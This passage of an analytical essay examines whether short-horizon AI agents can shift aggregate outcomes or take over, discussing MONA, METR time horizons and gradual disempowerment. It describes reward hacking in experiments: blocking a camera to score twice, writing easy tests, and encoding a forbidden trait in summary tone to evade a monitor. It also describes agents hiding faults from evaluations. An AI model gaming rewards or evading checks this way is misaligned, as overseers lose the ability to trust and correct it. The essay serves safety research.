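### How the cases bear on the premises

None of the cases tests the first premise, that agents act in nearly decomposable domains. The simulated sellers share one small market, so there is no second block for their effects to reach. The petrol station case could test the premise, because a local market is a plausible block. Researchers could check whether margins also rose in neighbouring towns without the software and, if so, by how much and how long afterwards.

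The table covers the other three premises, and "unclear" means that the evidence is mixed or does not settle the matter.

| Case | Short-run actions change the aggregate | Effects add up | Change outlasts the horizon | Shifted or steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers that value future profit (Calvano and colleagues) | No, horizon is long | Yes | No, horizon is long | Steered |
| Sellers that ignore future profit (Asker and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, with one learning rule | Yes | Shifted |
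| Sellers that ignore rivals (Hansen and colleagues) | Unclear, outcome period is long | Yes, when noise is low | No, outcome period is long | Shifted |
| German petrol stations (Assad and colleagues) | Unclear, horizon unknown | Yes, when both stations adopt | Unclear | Unclear |
| Social media feeds | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested | Unclear |
| Words favoured by ChatGPT (Yakura and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, though "delve" later reversed | Shifted |
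| Conversations with Claude (Sharma and colleagues) | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested | Unclear |

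## Whether short horizons confine what AI systems bring about

Sellers that ignored future profit and a chatbot that overused "delve" both changed aggregate outcomes far beyond their own time horizons. These cases don't contradict the confinement claim, because neither the sellers nor the chatbot were pursuing a long-run outcome. A defender of the claim can accept every premise of the aggregation argument and still hold that short horizons prevent the worst case, in which an AI system deliberately takes control from people.

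### The case for short-horizon AI

Barak and Edelman build this defence around a competition between two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI. They argue that people would lose control only if AI with long-term goals were so much more useful in several key domains that anyone using AI with short-term goals fell far behind.

Their distinction between short-term and long-term goals depends on complexity and the number of people involved as well as on time. Choosing stocks to maximise next week's return is a short-term goal. Designing a bridge to stand for a century is also a short-term goal, because engineers can test the design before building it. Devising a strategy to maximise a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal.

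Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to bring diminishing returns at long range. Elaborate weather models beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as forecasts extend further ahead. Barak and Edelman think business and politics are similar, and they cite cognitive tests from the Swedish army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above it and earned a third as much as the executives. This is weak evidence, because companies also choose executives for experience and social skill, and the executives' high pay could mean that small differences in ability matter a great deal in the job.

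Training is also harder over long periods. Suppose a system gets its only reward at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. About 37 per cent of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000, so the system rarely receives a reward to learn from on the longer task. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems mostly on short-term objectives. Such training would reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal were correlated with or causally related to the short-term objectives.

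They illustrate the last point with GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word. A model that writes "blah" repeatedly scores badly at first, but after about ten repetitions the next "blah" is almost certain and scores very well. A model that maximised its total score over a long text might therefore write "blah" repeatedly despite the low early scores. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

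A related proposal would divide AI work into bounded services. Each service does one defined job within fixed limits on time and computing power, returns the result and stops. A company might use one service to survey customers, another to design a product and a third to test it, while managers choose among the results at each stage. Only the managers then need a long-run aim. They also have to watch the combined effect of all the services, since each service deals only with its own job.

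### Training an agent one step at a time

*MONA*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a way to train agents with short outcome periods that can still do useful long-term work. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval of this step

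The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what follows. The researchers prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because those are not part of its objective. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of the present step.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model graded the tests for validity and correctness, and this grade counted a tenth as much as the share of tests the program passed. Suppose that easier tests lower the grade from 0.9 to 0.8 but raise the pass rate from 0.6 to 1. The reward then falls by 0.01 for the lower grade and rises by 0.4 for the higher pass rate, so ordinary training reinforces writing the easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the grade alone,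 so it reinforces writing the better tests.

The researchers trained on 649 problems and ran each method ten times. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse programs, as separate high-quality tests showed. However, the researchers had instructed the model to program badly, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

In a second experiment, a model summarised each loan application and then made its decision from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of a personal characteristic the model was supposed to ignore. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey the characteristic through the tone of the summary, but under MONA it did not. The hidden signals returned when the researchers based MONA's approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading each summary. Basing approval on actual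 outcomes can therefore bring back the problem that MONA is meant to prevent.

The third experiment took place on a small grid, where an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The task ended when a camera detected a box falling in. If the agent blocked the camera first, it could score twice. The second point offset the penalty for 100 steps, far more than the detour took.

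Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took results for a neural network in this environment from the data that the MONA researchers had released, and then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one:

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

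Heath trained the agent in the last row for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes its poor performance to too little training. The result therefore does not show that learned overseers make agents useless, and the absence of cheating is only weak evidence of safety.

Much depends on the overseer, even in the original experiments. In a podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why an agent would avoid easy tests if they were as correct as thorough ones. Lindner answered that MONA adds no pressure towards easy tests, and that the grading model probably favoured thorough ones slightly. Filan also raised the AI researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer who judges a step by imagining its consequences can get them wrong, so an agent may learn steps that only seem to lead to good outcomes.

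An overseer's mistakes can become a bias shared across a large population, because every agent trained on the same approval learns from them. An overseer who judges agents one by one may also approve a push of 0.001 degrees, which is harmless unless a million agents make it. The MONA researchers tested an auction with two agents, expecting ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored such deals but never settled on them under ordinary training or MONA. The test was therefore inconclusive, and how MONA performs in populations remains unknown.

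### Whether developers still have to choose short horizons

When Barak and Edelman wrote their essay in 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. It has since driven large gains in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original data.

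The reported time horizon of about one work week for recent models is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A reported horizon of 40 hours might then really be 17 hours or 92 hours.

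Even 17 hours of skilled human work is far more than most customer conversations involve. Task length differs from outcome period, but finishing a task that long usually requires a system to choose early steps for the sake of later ones. An operator who restricts a capable model to outcomes within one conversation is therefore making a design choice, at least for work whose results software can check.

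Capability still limits what AI can do on messier work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do on real research tasks. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, which show, for example, that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time has grown more slowly than the trend predicts. These findings support Barak and Edelman's view that AI is most useful where people can judge the result soon.

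If short horizons are a choice, competition can change that choice. The MONA researchers do not recommend their method for today's systems because it can reduce performance and present risks are limited. Companies may keep calling their systems short-term while the horizon grows from an hour to a week and then to a quarter. Even an advantage worth 50 per cent more computing power might persuade most companies to switch to long-horizon systems. Researchers who want to preserve this choice could try using only systems trained over one-day horizons to complete a task that needs a month of planning.

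### When many systems weaken the same checks

Critics of Barak and Edelman's essay point to a danger that can begin without a long-term goal. Suppose a company judges a software agent by what users report in the first hour after a release. The agent can score well by writing good software or by writing software whose faults stay hidden for that hour, and it can do the latter without any interest in what happens afterward.

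If companies across an economy judge their systems this way, many systems gain from making evaluation less reliable, even when their tasks are unrelated. Some of these systems may be evaluating other AI systems. The aggregate here is how well people can tell what AI is doing, and the agents share a bias because weaker checks make it easier for every agent to score well.

Correcting the problem can lengthen agents' horizons. If the company discovers hidden faults a month later and penalises the agent for them in training, honest agents pass the new test, but so do agents that hide faults for more than a month. To do that deliberately, an agent must take account of effects more than a month away. If 5 per cent of dishonest agents look that far ahead, and each round of correction removes none of them and half of the rest, they make up 63 per cent of the remaining dishonest agents after five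 rounds.

Companies have good reasons to stop this, since an agent that hides its faults does them as much harm as an employee who falsifies the accounts. This reply is convincing when the harm falls on the company, but weaker when it falls on customers or the public, or when the company can remove the visible problem with a quick round of retraining.

MONA blocks this route as long as developers keep later outcomes out of training and do not choose among trained models by their long-run results.

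### The part of the future that chaos leaves alone

Barak and Edelman's argument about diminishing returns relies partly on chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow until a detailed forecast is no more accurate than the long-run average. Critics object that chaos describes systems that stay within fixed bounds, whereas resources and technology can keep accumulating for a very long time. A defender can answer by dividing the future into a predictable part, which follows simple trends, and a chaotic part, which is unpredictable at long range. Greater intelligence would then help little with either part.

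Slow aggregates are predictable. Forecasters cannot predict the weather on a particular day in January five years from now, but they can predict that London will be colder that January than in July. In the two-room building, someone opening a door at random might make one cubicle's temperature hard to predict. The temperature gap between the rooms would still close by about 0.2 per cent per step, so it can be forecast with one multiplication.

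This supports Barak and Edelman on one point, because a far-sighted AI would have little advantage over a person in forecasting such an aggregate. But it also means that a bias shared by many agents can shift the aggregate despite chaos.

Chaos does not rule out long-term planning. A central bank can aim for lower inflation next year without predicting the price of any particular loaf of bread. A planner can set a target for a slow-changing aggregate and work back to the faster processes that affect it. Diminishing returns to long-term planning are more plausible in a contest, where opponents notice a plan and change their behaviour in response.

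### Takeover and cumulative change

A takeover of the kind Barak and Edelman discuss requires someone to sustain one plan until it succeeds. Suppose the plan takes 20 steps, and at each step the action with the highest immediate reward has a 30 per cent chance of also being the one the plan requires. If these chances are independent, an agent that considers only immediate rewards has a 0.3^20 chance of completing the plan, or about one in 29 billion.

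Cumulative change, by contrast, does not require the actions to fit together. Suppose a million agents each make 20 independent choices. Thirty per cent of the choices push an aggregate up, 28 per cent push it down by the same amount, and the rest have no effect on it. The upward pushes outnumber the downward ones by about 400,000, and chance typically changes that figure by only about 3,400.

Short horizons therefore remain a real obstacle to takeover, with some exceptions. A person or a far-sighted AI system could divide a long plan into small jobs that each pay immediately and give them to short-horizon agents. Only whoever assigns the jobs would need a long horizon. A short horizon also does not protect against an action that is dangerous in a single step. The MONA paper advises developers to keep each step safely below the size at which it could do unacceptable harm, but admits that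 nobody knows how short a step would have to be for a system far more capable than people.

Cumulative change is easier to oppose in one respect, because a process that only shifts an aggregate does not act to counter that opposition. But people who want to keep the agents may resist, just as occupants who like warm desks might if an engineer removed their heaters.

### Whether slow change leaves time to correct it

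The best defence against cumulative change is that it is slow, which gives people time to correct it. In the two-room building, a technician measured the gap only every 50 steps and each time removed half of what the small heater had added. This kept the extra gap below 0.09 degrees, when it would otherwise have eventually reached 0.5. People can also remove the heater or change the rules.

But people can notice a change and still fail to reverse it. Scientists have measured the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere continuously since 1958, and it has kept rising. Governments did agree in 1987 to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but those chemicals came from few producers and had substitutes. An effect that comes from AI agents in every industry would probably be more like the rise in carbon dioxide.

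*Gradual disempowerment* is a deeper problem because the institutions people rely on for correction may themselves weaken. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, strikes and boycotts lose force and governments have less reason to listen to their citizens, even if no AI system seeks power.

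A small model shows what difference it makes. Let y measure how far an aggregate has moved, where 0 means no change and 1 means that institutions can no longer correct it. Suppose they undo

0.02 × y × (1 − y)

in each step. The factor y means that a larger change provokes a larger response, and 1 − y is the share of institutional strength that remains. The response is greatest at y = 0.5, where it undoes 0.005 per step.

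If agents add 0.004 per step, the aggregate settles at about 0.28, but if they add 0.006, it never settles and reaches 1 after about 514 steps. Someone who measured the restoring rate at the beginning would find about 2 per cent per step and wrongly predict that the aggregate would settle at 0.3 under the larger push. By the halfway point, the change has slowed to a sixth of its original speed, so an observer might also conclude that the institutions are bringing it under control. It then speeds up again as they weaken.

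Nobody has measured whether real institutions behave like this. Critics can reasonably doubt the factor 1 − y, because influence does not depend only on labour. Pensioners and shareholders keep votes and property without working. AI can also strengthen correction. Barak and Edelman expect people to use short-term systems to monitor other AI systems, detect misinformation and protect computers from attack. If such tools improve as fast as the agents spread, the restoring force may grow instead of shrinking.

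These replies make gradual disempowerment far from inevitable, but they depend on people keeping independent ways to notice changes and respond to them. Votes matter only while officials carry out the results, and monitoring tools are less useful if they share the agents' errors. People also have to be paying attention to correct a change, as the history of "delve" suggests. Slow build-up is therefore a good defence against combined effects that someone measures and has both the power and a reason to correct.

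### Remedies for agents and remedies for aggregates

Developers usually try to improve the individual agent, for example by testing it, retraining it or shortening its horizon. This can reduce a common bias at its source, but it leaves the total dependent on how many agents people use. If 1,000 agents each introduce one error a week, the review team that can correct only 800 falls behind, and the company can respond in several ways:

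| What the company does | Errors per week | Uncorrected errors after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 10,400 |
| Retrains the agents to make 10% fewer errors | 900 | 5,200 |
| Retrains the agents to make 25% fewer errors | 750 | 0 |
| Does the same, then adds 400 agents | 1,050 | 13,000 |
| Limits the agents' work to 800 errors a week in total | 800 | 0 |

The fourth row describes a realistic danger because people are more inclined to use better agents. Each agent in that row is safer than those in the first row, but the backlog is larger.

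Monitoring the aggregate makes it unnecessary to find a tiny bias in each agent. The review team can count its backlog without knowing which agents caused it, and it can see the effects of interactions that no test of a single agent would reveal. But someone has to decide in advance what to count, and a backlog is much easier to measure than people's ability to judge evidence. Someone also has to respond to what the monitoring finds, and the people who monitor and respond become the slow controllers that short-horizon agents lack. If a company gives this job to an AI system, that system needs a long horizon, and the confinement claim no longer covers it.

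Using more diverse models helps when their biases differ. If four models have independent biases of similar size, their average bias is typically half as large as that of one model. If the biases have a correlation of 0.5, using four models reduces the average bias by only about a fifth, and no number of models reduces it by more than about 30 per cent. Diversity does not reduce a bias that comes from a shared objective, such as closing tickets by the end of the day.

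Designers can also include long-run damage in each agent's short-run objective. In the earlier heater example, each step of heating was worth 0.1 units to the user and eventually caused 0.5 units of damage. A far-sighted overseer could subtract 0.5 from the agent's reward for each step of heating, and then even an agent with a one-step outcome period would leave the heater off. MONA's approval term could apply this penalty. But the overseer has to know how quickly the aggregate recovers. If the true restoring rate is 0.002 and the overseer believes it is 0.02, the estimated damage is only 0.05 units and the agent keeps heating.

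**Caps on total activity** limit the agents' combined push even if nobody knows each agent's bias. They stop useful work as well as harmful work, so they make most sense when the aggregate recovers slowly or its restoring force has a known capacity. A cap at a single company may just move the work and its errors to competitors, so when many companies affect the same aggregate, the cap has to cover all of them.
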